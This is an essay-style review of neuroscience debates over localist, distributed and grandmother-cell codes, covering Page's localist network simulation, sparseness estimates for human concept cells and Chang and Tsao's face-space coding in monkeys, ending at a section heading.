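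Bowers had anticipated this reply, arguing that if PDP models turned out to learn sparse or coarse codes, a widespread assumption about them would be false. Plaut and McClelland point out that most of the researchers he cites for the assumption are localists. They are entitled to reject it, but an approach that allows any degree of sparsity is hard to test by measuring sparsity in one brain area. Their claim about tasks is easier to test. It would be weakened if neurons involved in learning arbitrary pairs, such as faces and names, regularly had less sparse responses than neurons involved in tasks where similar items call for similar responses.

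Their scheme has no formula for perplexity, and things that seem unrelated to an experimenter may be related for the person whose neurons are recorded. One solution would be to count two things as related if they produce similar patterns across the other neurons. This may be feasible, since Plaut and McClelland cite recordings from monkeys in which the patterns produced by pictures of natural and man-made objects formed clusters. They care more about these similarities than about whether the responses of single neurons are easy to interpret.

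### A single continuum

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argue that it may be more sensible to describe a neural code by a single dimension, its sparseness, than to classify it as distributed, localist or grandmother-cell coding. These categories, they argue, are difficult to apply to real data and seem to lie on the same continuum. They also doubt that the whole brain uses one code. Early sensory areas may use distributed codes, and higher areas may use sparser codes that are less affected by changes in appearance.

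There is good evidence that neurons vary continuously in sparseness. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports such a continuum in two visual areas of the monkey brain. The researchers used a model to predict each neuron's responses to 1.2 million images, then compared the sparseness of those predictions with the sparseness of the neuron's recorded responses to 75 images. The correlation was 0.54 across 443 neurons in the first visual area and 0.66 across 205 neurons in a later one.

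But localist codes don't occupy one end of this continuum. The unit that fires 10 times a second for Ada and 8 times for everyone else would be at the distributed end, even though it could belong to a localist code. The unit that fires for Ada and a cup would be close to the grandmother-cell end.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman could reply that nobody could identify the first unit in practice. In half a second, it fires about five times for Ada and four times for anyone else. If its spikes are about as irregular as those of most neurons in the cortex, a count of five typically varies by about two from one showing to the next. An experimenter would have to show each picture about 36 times for the difference to be twice its standard error. This difficulty is a good reason to report sparseness, which is much easier to measure, but it doesn't make the code distributed. A brain with 36 independent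 copies of the unit could average over them and detect the same difference in a single showing.

### Fourteen neurons and twenty faces

In *Representational Capacity of Face Coding in Monkeys*, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) asked how many more faces they could distinguish from the neurons' responses as they added neurons. They concluded that the code for faces is "highly distributed".

The 14 neurons came from the temporal cortex of one monkey, and each responded at least twice as strongly to its best face as to any picture that wasn't a face. The researchers showed the monkey 20 human and monkey faces, ten times each, and counted the spikes between 100 and 600 milliseconds after each face appeared. They recorded the neurons at different times and combined the counts as if all 14 had been active together.

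They measured the results in *bits*. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so identifying one face out of 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Rolls, Treves and Tovee analysed the same neurons in *The representational capacity of the distributed encoding of information*. One neuron provided 0.33 bits on average and allowed them to identify the face 14% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. All 14 neurons together provided 2.77 bits and allowed them to identify it 67% of the time, whereas Abbott and colleagues give an accuracy of about 80%.

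The information rose almost in a straight line as they added neurons, until it approached the 4.3-bit limit. This means that the number of faces a larger set could distinguish should grow exponentially. Abbott and colleagues estimated that *N* neurons of this type could distinguish about

3 × 2^(0.4*N*)

faces with 50% accuracy. Each additional neuron multiplies the number by 2^0.4, or about 1.3. Ten neurons could distinguish 48 faces, 20 could distinguish 768, and 50 could distinguish about three million. The estimate relies on simulated responses to a much larger number of faces than the 20 in the experiment.

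A strictly local code can represent only as many faces as it has cells, so the researchers took exponential growth in this capacity as strong evidence of a distributed code.

Rolls and colleagues add that the growth depends on the neurons responding differently from one another, since a second copy of the same neuron would be redundant. Samengo and Treves (2002), in *Representational capacity of a set of independent neurons*, showed mathematically that the information from independent neurons at first rises linearly with the number of neurons, then levels off. The linear rise is therefore good evidence that the 14 neurons provided largely separate information, but each may still have been dedicated to a face the experimenters hadn't shown.

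### Page's localist network

Page tested the argument by making the same measurements on a network he knew to be localist. He used 110 pictures of faces, showing about 16 people with seven expressions each. Earlier researchers had reduced each picture from 10,000 pixels to 50 numbers, which give its position along the 50 directions in which the pictures vary most.

The network had 50 input units and 110 output units, one for each picture. Page set the weights of each output unit to the 50 numbers of its own picture. When he presented a picture, output unit *i* received the input

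*I*ᵢ = 2 − *d*ᵢ + noise

where *d*ᵢ is the distance between that picture and the unit's own, treating the 50 numbers as coordinates. The distance is zero for the unit's own picture, so that picture gives the unit its highest average input.

The output units then competed. The activity *y*ᵢ of each unit started at zero and changed at the rate

d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −0.2*y*ᵢ − 0.4*J*ᵢ + *I*ᵢ + noise

where *J*ᵢ is the activity of the unit's strongest rival. The input raises a unit's activity, the rival lowers it, and some of it leaks away. The first unit to reach an activity of 1 identified the picture. Page set the noise high enough for the network to make mistakes, and then reduced it until the mistakes stopped. The network then identified all 110 pictures correctly ten times in a row.

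Page next treated the output units as if they were neurons in a monkey. He averaged their activity over a period similar to the one used in the monkey experiment and calculated how much information groups of up to 14 units carried about which picture he had presented. He excluded each picture's own unit, because an experimenter who records from 14 neurons is very unlikely to find the one dedicated to a test face.

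| | Monkey neurons | Page's localist network |
|---|---|---|
| Information per cell | 0.35 to 0.5 bits | 0.23 to 0.4 bits |
| Faces distinguished with 50% accuracy | About 3 × 2^(0.4*N*) | 9 × 2^(0.24*N*) to 6.5 × 2^(0.42*N*) |
| Mean activity fraction | 0.65 and 0.77, in two studies | 0.85 |

The higher information figures are overestimates because they come from fitting and testing the calculation on the same trials, and the lower figures correct for this. Page had not adjusted his network to match the monkey results, but in both sets of data, information rises almost linearly with the number of cells or units, and the number of faces they can represent grows exponentially. By the same reasoning, 100 of his units could represent at least 150 million faces, although he had built the network with one unit for each of 110 pictures.

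The sparseness measures were just as misleading. Rolls and Treves had written that activity fractions above about 0.60 indicate a "very distributed code", and Page's network had an average of 0.85. Page also calculated *S*, a measure that Quian Quiroga and Kreiman discuss. It ranges from −1, if every unit responds fully to everything, to 1 for an all-or-none grandmother cell. The network averaged −0.23. It therefore looked more distributed than the monkey neurons.

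The activity fraction of 0.85 is probably partly due to the constant 2 in the input formula, which raises every response, much as the background of 8 spikes does in the first example. A smaller constant would probably have given a lower value without changing which picture each unit prefers. Page's conclusion would still hold, because a value that depends on such a constant can't show whether a code is localist.

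The network is localist for pictures but may not be for people. A unit for Ada smiling might respond more to Beth smiling than to Ada angry. None of the units is a grandmother cell in Coltheart's sense, since each stands for one person with one expression.

### Information from weaker responses

The units in Page's network respond more strongly to pictures that more closely resemble their own, so their responses also carry information about other pictures. The cell for Page's great-aunt, for example, would respond quite strongly to his grandmother, who looks like her, but hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. An experimenter could use the cell's response to tell these two apart, although the cell stands for neither.

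Several such units together can distinguish many faces, much as a phone can find its position from its distances to a few transmitters. Suppose two numbers are enough to describe a face. Ada's face is at (0, 0), Beth's at (1, 0) and Clara's at (0, 1), and each has a unit whose response is 2 minus the distance from that face. The table shows how these units respond to two strangers' faces, at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5).

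| | First stranger | Second stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's unit | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Beth's unit | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Clara's unit | 1.29 | 0.42 |

Neither stranger has a unit, but Clara's unit distinguishes them.

The exponential growth has the same explanation. Suppose each unit shows only whether a face is near its own face or far from it. One unit then sorts faces into two groups, two units into up to four, and ten units into up to 1,024. To get this many groups, the units' own faces must differ in enough ways for each unit to divide the groups formed by the others. The 50 numbers in Page's pictures leave plenty of room for such differences. Each unit adds less than one bit because noise makes each division less reliable.

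The argument from exponential growth therefore depends on wrongly equating the number of faces a population can distinguish with the number that have their own unit. These numbers are the same only if each cell fires for one face and is silent for all others. The monkey data rule out this exclusive kind of grandmother cell for the 14 neurons, but Page points out that the neurons' graded responses had already done so.

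After presenting schematic faces to a model of neurons, the psychologist Arnold Trehub also questioned whether broad responses imply a distributed code. Many researchers had assumed that because each face cell responds to many faces, only a group of cells could identify a particular face.

A distributed network could produce the same curve as Page's simulation, so the curve is not evidence that the monkey neurons belonged to either a localist or a distributed code.

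### Dot-product decoding

Rolls defines a local representation as one in which a single neuron's activity provides all the information that a particular thing is present, and adds that such a neuron either fires or doesn't. Page's network isn't local in this sense, so Rolls could accept all the results and reply that Page is using the word differently. Rolls anticipates that localists might relax their definition, and says it would be interesting to see how close they then came to his own account, in which faces have "sparse distributed" representations with graded responses.

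This is a fair reply to Page's use of the word, but it weakens Rolls's case against localist theories. Page's looser definition, which he had published in 2000, doesn't require all-or-none cells. If Rolls's evidence counts only against such cells, it isn't evidence against Page's theory.

Rolls also argues for distributed codes on the grounds that other neurons could easily read them by *dot-product decoding*, in which a receiving neuron takes a weighted sum of the signals. Suppose two neurons fire an average of 20 and 9 times a second for Ada's face, and 9 and 20 times for Beth's. One receiving neuron has the weights (20, 9) and another has (9, 20). If the two neurons fire 14 and 8 times, the first receiving neuron gets 14 × 20 + 8 × 9 = 352 and the second gets 14 × 9 + 8 × 20 = 286. The first sum is larger, so the face is more likely to be Ada's.

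For the monkey data, Rolls and colleagues divided each sum by the magnitudes of the two firing-rate vectors, so that a face wouldn't be chosen just because it made the neurons fire more. With all 14 neurons, this simple method identified the face 66% of the time, almost as often as a nearly optimal statistical method. It extracted 2.30 bits of information, 83% as much as the statistical method.

Page replies that the receiving neurons in this account are what he means by localist units. A neuron whose weights match Ada's pattern, and which responds more to Ada than to anyone else, is a unit for Ada. He adds that the monkey neurons might be receiving neurons of this kind. A localist code could then also generalise in the way that Rolls considers an advantage of distributed codes. Rolls gives the example of a grandmother who usually wears glasses. Without them, her picture matches the stored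 pattern slightly less well, but still well enough. He thinks a local code might need a separate cell for each of her appearances. But a unit for her in Page's network would also respond slightly less to a picture without the glasses, and could still be the most active unit.

Rolls could answer that a receiving neuron doesn't have to stand for one person. Rolls (2007) says the face neurons send signals to the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, which learn what rewards or punishments go with each face. A neuron there might have weights that make it respond to everyone who brings food. It would use dot-product decoding, and the animal could behave appropriately towards each person without having a unit for any individual. This seems to be Rolls's best answer, because Page's reply applies only to neurons whose weights match one familiar face.

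He could also point out that Page excluded each picture's own unit and could still identify many pictures from the other units. If the other units are enough, it is unclear why the brain would need a dedicated one. Page could reply that a later neuron that identified Ada from the other units' signals would itself be a unit for her. But the brain might never need such a neuron if it used those signals only to decide what to do.

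Rolls also claims that distributed codes have an advantage in speed. The 14 neurons provided 1.49 bits in 50 milliseconds, more than half of what they provided in 500 milliseconds. A neuron that fires 20 times a second averages one spike in 50 milliseconds, so the firing rate of a single neuron would be hard to judge in that time. A localist system could be as fast if it had many copies of each unit, but it would need more neurons.

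The two kinds of code could also work together. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, argue that a code of grandmother cells can be efficient, but only if other cells provide a distributed code for the input. In Page's network, for example, 50 shared input units supply all 110 dedicated units.

### Responses that peak at learned patterns

Page thinks better evidence for a localist code would be cells that respond most strongly to exactly the things an animal has learned. He cites a 1994 experiment in which Sakai, Naya and Miyashita trained monkeys to associate pairs of visual patterns. They generated the patterns from a few numbers, so they could change each pattern gradually. Some cells in the temporal cortex responded more to both patterns of a learned pair than to other patterns. These responses weakened as the experimenters changed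 the patterns away from the ones the monkeys had learned.

A sparseness value could not have revealed this, because it does not depend on which pattern produces which response. The result is good evidence that learning had shaped the cells, but weaker evidence for a localist code. The cells responded to both patterns in a pair, so they may have been units for the pair but not for either pattern alone. The code would be localist for pairs only if every learned pair had such a cell.

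Page says that a fully distributed model doesn't predict peaks at the learned patterns. To check this, someone would need to train a distributed network on the same pairs and change the patterns in the same way. It would also help to test each monkey cell with all the pairs the monkey had learned, since a unit in a distributed code might have peaks at several of them.

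## Concept cells in the human brain

Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe respond to very different pictures of one person, and sometimes also to the person's written name. Researchers now call them *concept cells*. They are the best-known candidates for grandmother cells in people. Researchers use statistics from hundreds of neurons to estimate what else these cells respond to.

### The 2005 recordings

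While recording from epilepsy patients, Quian Quiroga's group found a unit that responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton. Other units responded only to the Beatles, to cartoons from *The Simpsons* or to the basketball player Michael Jordan. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes the group's subsequent systematic search for such units.

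The researchers began with a screening session, usually early in the morning, in which a patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, some of them chosen after interviewing the patient. They then identified which pictures had produced a response and held a testing session with three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things. A testing session used about 89 pictures, and each appeared six times, for one second each time. The patients pressed a key to indicate whether the picture contained a human face, which kept their attention on the screen.

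Eight patients took part in 21 testing sessions, which yielded 993 units. Of these, 343 were single neurons and 650 were *multi-units*, in which the spikes probably came from several neighbouring cells. A unit counted as responding to a picture if it fired at least twice between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared and its firing was more than five standard deviations above its average before the picture. By this strict standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and they responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average.

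The researchers next asked whether a unit's firing separated the pictures of one person from all the others. Their measure, the *area under the ROC curve*, is the chance that a random picture of the person produces more spikes than a random other picture, counting ties as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for none. They called a unit invariant if its area was larger than the areas for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed this test: 38 for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods.

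This is good evidence of invariance, but it doesn't test whether a unit responds to only one person. A unit that fired equally for seven pictures of one actress and five of another, and for none of 75 other pictures, would still have an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 for the first actress. Eight of the 51 invariant units did respond to two people or objects.

The most famous unit was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston alone and to none of the others, so its area under the ROC curve was 1. It fired about five times between 300 and 600 milliseconds after each picture of her appeared and was almost silent the rest of the time. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, which is odd for a unit that stands for Aniston, although the patient may have been paying more attention to Pitt.

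In another patient, a unit in the right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the words "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not to pictures of Catwoman that did not show her.

A written name looks nothing like a photograph, so responses to names are the best evidence that a unit's firing depends on who the person is. The researchers tested names in 18 of the 21 sessions. Eight units responded to pictures of a person or object and to the matching name, but to no other name. The evidence for most of the invariant units therefore comes only from pictures.

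### Luke Skywalker and Yoda

The Aniston neuron later also responded to Lisa Kudrow. In another patient, a neuron in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, fired for pictures of Luke Skywalker from *Star Wars*, his written name, and his name spoken by synthetic male and female voices. The patient saw one picture of Yoda, another *Star Wars* character, and the neuron fired for that too.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already decided against claiming that each neuron stands for just one thing, for three reasons:

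- Some units responded to more than one person or object.
- A session of about 30 minutes covers only a tiny part of what a patient might respond to.
- They found pictures that activated these neurons in that short time, which suggests that each neuron responds to more than one kind of thing.

The argument from how easily they found responses is the most powerful, because it also applies to units that responded to only one person.

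They also rejected the opposite extreme, in which recognition depends on many broadly responding neurons, because most of the neurons did not respond to most of the pictures. They concluded that the code is sparse, invariant and "explicit", meaning that very few neurons are enough to tell which person is present.

### From 100 pictures to everything a person knows

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used the argument about how easily experimenters find these neurons to estimate sparseness. They defined sparseness, *a*, as the share of all the things a person knows that make a neuron respond. This is simpler than Rolls's activity fraction because it counts each response only as a yes or a no.

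They started by treating every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a neuron then responds to *s* pictures out of *S*, the probability density for *a* becomes

*p*(*a*) = (*S* + 1) × [*S*! / (*s*!(*S* − *s*)!)] × *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*)

For a neuron that responds to one picture out of 100, the most likely value of *a* is 1% and the average is about 2%. For a neuron that responds to none, the most likely value is 0, but the average is still about 1%, largely because of the starting assumption. One neuron therefore provides very little information about *a*. Waydo and colleagues improved the estimate by using whole sessions. They calculated the probability of each value of *a*, given how many units responded and how many pictures produced a response.

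They had data from 1,425 units, recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. With the threshold of five standard deviations, the average estimate of *a* was 0.54% and the most likely value was 0.23%. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the figures were 1.2% and 0.70%. They concluded that sparseness was probably between 0.2% and 1%.

To convert these percentages into numbers, they assumed that the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons and that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 distinct objects. The table applies these assumptions to three values in their range.

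| Sparseness | Neurons that respond to one thing | Things that activate one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 million | 20 to 60 |
| 0.54% | 5.4 million | 54 to 162 |
| 1% | 10 million | 100 to 300 |

Waydo and colleagues round the middle row to about five million neurons and 50 to 150 things.

A neuron that responds to many things can easily appear to respond to only one. Suppose that *a*, the chance that a neuron responds to any given thing, is 0.54%, and an experimenter shows 100 unrelated things. The chance that a neuron responds to none of them is 0.9946¹⁰⁰, or 58%. The chance that it responds to exactly one is 100 × 0.0054 × 0.9946⁹⁹, or 32%. So 42% of neurons respond to at least one thing, and about 76% of those respond to exactly one. If the patient knows 20,000 things, each of these neurons would respond, on average, to about 100 others that the experimenter didn't show. If the experimenter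 showed 1,000 things instead, only about 2% of the responsive neurons would respond to exactly one.

### What the estimate assumes

The calculation treats responses to different pictures as independent. But one neuron responded to both Aniston and Kudrow, and another to both Luke and Yoda, which suggests that the responses aren't quite independent. If the 100 things a neuron responds to come in clusters of associated people and places, they may represent far fewer than 100 unrelated concepts.

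The estimate also assumes that every recorded unit helps to represent something. Some may serve another function, in which case the rest respond to more things than the estimate suggests. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, the average rose from 0.54% to 0.9%.

Neurons that never fire during a session have the opposite effect. A bundle of four wires in the hippocampus can have 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers usually identify only one to five units on an electrode. If the missing neurons belong to the same code and respond to very few things, the true sparseness is much lower. Patients also saw pictures of celebrities, landmarks and family members, which may activate more neurons than pictures of less familiar things do. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper limit.

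The most problematic assumption is that all the neurons have the same sparseness. If *a* is 0.54%, an average session of 42 units and 88 pictures should have about 16 responsive units, each responding to 1.3 pictures. In the recordings, an average of only eight units responded, each to at least two pictures. Waydo and colleagues say that their model agrees "very well" with the data, but they were comparing how often a picture activated two or more units (2.2% predicted, 4.1% observed). One would expect fewer responsive units than the model predicts, each responding to more pictures, if a few neurons respond fairly often and the rest hardly ever do.

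### Two groups of neurons

*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) tested this idea on newer data from the same research group. The data included 1,194 units in the hippocampus, and the patients saw an average of 97 pictures. A model in which every unit has the same sparseness fit very poorly, even at the best value of 0.26%. When the model allowed two groups, the best fit had 6% of the units responding to 2.6% of things and 94% responding to only 0.1%.

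The table compares the recorded numbers of hippocampal units with the numbers that follow from these rounded values.

| Pictures a unit responded to | Recorded | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

The one-group model predicts twice as many units with a single response as the researchers found, and almost none with three or more. Magyar and Collins also tried a model with one active group and one silent group. It fitted better but predicted too few units with exactly one response, which suggests that most of the quiet units do respond to something.

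Many of the "units" were several neurons. When Magyar and Collins assumed that two-thirds of the units contained two neurons each, the quiet group grew to 96% and its sparseness fell to 0.06%. For someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, a neuron in the quiet group would then respond to between 6 and 18 of them, while a neuron in the busier group, with a sparseness of 2.4%, would respond to between 240 and 720. The earlier estimate of 50 to 150 is an average that describes neither group well.

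In the two-group model, about seven in eight neurons that respond to exactly one picture belong to the quiet group. These neurons probably respond to far fewer other things than Waydo and colleagues' average suggests, though still to more than one.

The model fitted well in the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, less well in the amygdala and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex. Even where it fitted well, there may be more than two groups, because the data can't separate groups with similar sparseness. Magyar and Collins add that a neuron's group may depend on the subject matter, so a neuron that hardly ever responds to film stars might respond often to tunes. If so, 0.06% may be too low for everything that a person knows.

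### How many concepts come to mind?

A picture of Aniston may also make a patient think of *Friends*, Kudrow or a particular evening in front of the television. A neuron that responds to the picture might stand for any of these. Magyar and Collins express this as

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per neuron) / total number of concepts

They think that a person has far more than 30,000 concepts, because people know tens of thousands of words and can remember thousands of pictures seen in one day. If a person has a million concepts and the sparseness is 0.06%, each neuron could stand for one concept only if every picture activated about 600 concepts. If a picture activates only 20 concepts, each neuron stands for about 30.

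Magyar and Collins conclude that even this low sparseness is much too high for the simplest local code, in which each neuron represents one concept and only one concept is active at a time. Eight years earlier, Collins and Jin had argued that the 2005 data agreed well with grandmother cells, and that the quiet cells could code for 100,000 or more categories. That figure allows for silent cells that the electrodes missed, which they thought might outnumber the recorded cells by 30 to one. Dividing 0.06% by 30 gives one thing in 50,000, which would suit a grandmother cell much better. But this result depends mostly on neurons nobody has recorded. If many of them play no part in representing people and objects, the correction is too large.

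### Bowers's objection

In 2009, Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things estimated to activate one neuron might all be views of the same person. If so, the estimate would be compatible with a grandmother cell for Aniston that responds to many views of her.

Plaut and McClelland replied that Waydo and colleagues had estimated the share of *distinct* things that a neuron responds to. If each neuron responded to only one thing, even the lowest estimate, 0.2%, would mean that the neurons could represent at most 500 things, the same limit as for exclusive grandmother cells.

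This answer seems right to me if these neurons cover everything a person recognises. Bowers's argument still fails under the two-group model, because a sparseness of 0.06% would allow only about 1,700 things. His argument would be stronger for any session with several pictures of the same person, because a neuron that responded only to that person would seem to respond to several things.

Waydo and colleagues raise the possibility that the neurons signal that something is recent or familiar, as part of a memory system that keeps track of perhaps a few hundred things at a time. A neuron could then respond to only one or a few of those things. However, it might stand for Jennifer Aniston only while the system was keeping track of her, which is not what most people mean by a grandmother cell. Recording from the same neuron over several months could test this, but in the 2005 study the electrodes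 stayed in for only 7 to 10 days.

### Faces, names and associations

A neuron could also respond to Aniston because of how she looks, just as a unit that seems to represent Ada might respond only to her mole. Such a neuron should respond to a stranger who looks like Aniston, but not to Aniston's written name.

More recent recordings suggest that this explanation could apply to many selective neurons, but not all. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 also responded to the matching written name, and the researchers use the term "concept cell" only for these 86. The other 228 may have responded to something visual in the picture, or the written name may have been a weaker reminder of the person than the photograph.

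The location of these units fits a partly visual explanation. In the 2005 study, invariance across pictures was most common in the parahippocampal gyrus (11 of 20 responsive units), but none of the eight units that responded to names were there. In the 2026 study, selective units in the parahippocampal cortex were significantly less likely to also respond to names than those in the hippocampus or amygdala. Units in the parahippocampal region may therefore depend more on what a picture looks like.

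Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that neurons in the medial temporal lobe tend not to represent sensory features. They think a full memory combines the mostly invariant response of these neurons with sensory details represented in the neocortex. Some of the neurons respond to a person's name, which supports the claim that those neurons don't represent sensory features. A good test for the others would be to change a photograph of Aniston gradually into one of a stranger and see whether the response changes with the features in the image or with the patient's judgement of who it shows.

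The 2026 study can't show how many concepts a neuron responds to, because its definition of a selective unit excludes any that responded to two pictures. The Luke Skywalker neuron would not have qualified in a session that included Yoda. The researchers also note that any of the unresponsive units might have qualified if the session had included the right concept.

The things that activate a neuron can also change. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a 2026 review, describes a hippocampal neuron that responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!* Nielsen and an aeroplane don't look alike, so the response probably reflects what the patient had learned. According to the review, pairing a picture that activates a neuron with one that doesn't can make the neuron respond to both within hours. An estimate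 of how many things a neuron responds to therefore applies only to the time of the recording.

Learned associations also make it hard to say what the neuron represents. It might represent aeroplanes and fire when Nielsen reminds the patient of one, or it might represent the film or the patient's memory of watching it. Magyar and Collins raise a similar doubt about the Aniston neuron, which might represent the memory of an episode in which she appeared.

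If a neuron represented one episode, its response to a person should depend on whether the rest of the scene fitted that episode. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, report that context did not modulate the responses of neurons in the medial temporal lobe. This is evidence that the neurons represent the people or places involved rather than episodes. It doesn't show that each neuron represents only one person or place, because a neuron could respond to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda in every context.

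McClelland argued from place cells that a neuron's firing can be interpreted only in context. This argument is weaker for a neuron that responds to the same person in every context. But if a neuron responds to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, the brain would still need other neurons to tell them apart.

### Are they grandmother cells?

Quian Quiroga and three colleagues argued that concept cells are not grandmother cells in a 2008 paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*. Barwich cites a science writer's more careful version, in which Quian Quiroga denies that they are grandmother cells "at least as they were initially conceived". Thorpe also doubts that they are grandmother cells.

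Bowers thinks concept cells support his best-response version of the grandmother cell hypothesis. Roy goes further and claims that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. He cites Barlow, who criticised the idea in 1972 but later wrote that grandmother cells exist and "can now be recorded from and studied reliably".

Some of this disagreement is about what "grandmother cell" means. The table shows how three definitions would classify the Luke Skywalker neuron after three possible results from further tests.

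| Further result | Responds only to one thing (Gross) | Responds most to one thing (Bowers) | Responds to a complex concept (Roy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fires strongly for Luke and weakly for Yoda | No | Yes, for Luke | Yes |
| It fires equally for every Jedi, the order to which both belong | Only if "Jedi" counts as one thing | Yes, if "Jedi" is a familiar class | Yes |
| It fires equally for Luke, Yoda and 20 unrelated things | No | No | Unclear |

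In the first two rows, the three writers could agree on exactly when the neuron fires and still disagree about whether it is a grandmother cell. Coltheart would call a neuron that fires for every Jedi a gnostic unit. His definition of a grandmother cell requires a single physical object, so it is hard to apply even to a neuron that fires only for Luke, who is fictional. The actor who plays Luke is a physical object, so an experimenter could show him in another role to test whether the neuron responds to the actor or the character, much as the Catwoman pictures distinguished a response to Halle Berry from a response to her costume.

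The third row depends on whether the neuron does in fact respond to unrelated things. The estimates of sparseness are strong evidence against the exclusive version. If each of the 1,194 hippocampal units responded to just one of 20,000 things, only about six units should have responded to any of the 97 pictures, but 175 did. The exclusive version could still be true if people have far fewer concepts, or if each picture activates dozens of them, but both suggestions need evidence of their own.

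The same figures don't refute Bowers's version, because the estimates count every response above a threshold as equal. The recordings don't establish it either, since testing it would require comparing how strongly a neuron responds to everything that activates it, including things the patient has not seen in the experiment.

Barwich and Roy's disagreement is partly about what it would take for the idea to succeed. Barwich says that grandmother cells "never became a success", and that popular science revived them after the discovery of the Aniston and Berry neurons. She discusses those neurons under the heading of sparse coding. She also criticises Bowers for arguing from what is possible, which she considers too weak a standard. In a 2020 commentary on her article, Roy agrees that failed ideas are worth studying but denies that grandmother cells are one of them.

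Roy is right that researchers have found neurons that meet his broad definition, which includes cells for categories. Barwich is also right that finding those neurons hasn't confirmed the narrower idea of a cell that responds to one person and nothing else, so the two claims are compatible. They would disagree about the facts if Roy claimed that the Aniston neuron responds to nothing unrelated to her, or if Barwich denied that it responds to very different pictures of her.

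Quian Quiroga and Kreiman disagreed with Bowers but praised him for bringing together evidence from psychological models and neurons. Their position and his version of the grandmother cell theory, in which a neuron represents whatever it responds to most strongly, are both compatible with a neuron that fires strongly for Luke Skywalker, weakly for Yoda and not at all for almost everything else.

Plaut and McClelland also ask whether these neurons have the job that Bowers gives them. His hypothesis is about how people visually recognise faces, words and objects, but the neurons are in a region associated mainly with memory. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still perceive pictures normally. Even a neuron that responded only to Aniston might therefore help a patient remember seeing her without being necessary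 for recognising her.

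## Face cells and what recognition depends on

Doctors decide where a patient's electrodes go, so it is hard to find out whether people need concept cells to recognise anyone. In monkeys, researchers can choose where to record, decide which faces the animal gets to know and switch cells off. They often work in the *face patches*, small regions of the temporal lobe that respond much more to faces than to other things. In AM, the last of these patches in the inferior temporal cortex, researchers had earlier found cells that responded to only a few individuals, whichever way the faces were turned. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, concluded that these cells do not represent individuals, although they had seemed to be the monkey equivalent of the Jennifer Aniston neuron.

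### Fifty numbers for a face

Chang and Tsao marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 photographs of faces to capture the face's shape. They then used software to morph every photograph until its landmarks sat in the average positions. The remaining differences, such as skin texture, made up the face's "appearance". The researchers kept the 25 directions in which the shapes varied most and the 25 in which the appearances varied most. Fifty numbers therefore describe each face, which is a point in a 50-dimensional *face space* with the average face at its centre.

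They generated 2,000 new faces from this space and showed each one to two monkeys for 150 milliseconds while recording from 205 face cells, 99 of them in AM. For each cell, they averaged the faces that had made it fire. The line from the centre of the space through this average is the cell's *axis*. Firing rose steadily along the whole length of the axis, so a weighted sum of the 50 numbers predicted the cell's firing fairly well.

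Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* gives the example of a cell whose axis combines nose width and eye size and that doesn't respond to changes in lip shape. Suppose we measure nose width and eye size in steps from the average. Cell 1 fires 10 times a second for an average face, plus 3 for each step of nose width and 3 for each step of eye size. Cell 2 adds 3 for each step of nose width but subtracts 3 for each step of eye size. A third cell is dedicated to Ada. It fires 16 times a second for her face and 4 fewer for each step away from it, in any direction.

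| | Nose, eyes | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Ada's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2, 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Clara | 1, 1 | 16 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Beth | 0, 2 | 16 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Average face | 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Cell 1 fires the same number of times for all three women's faces. The faces lie on a line at right angles to its axis, because eye size goes up one step for each step that nose width goes down. Cell 2 fires a different number of times for each face, and the two counts together identify the exact face. If cell 1 fires 16 times, the nose and eye numbers must add up to 2, and if cell 2 also fires 10 times, they must be equal, so both are 1 and the face is Clara's.

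Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces in much the same way. They used the responses to 1,999 faces to work out how firing rates relate to the 50 numbers, then predicted the numbers for the remaining face. With all 205 cells, they could pick the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing.

### Why this seemed to exclude cells for individuals

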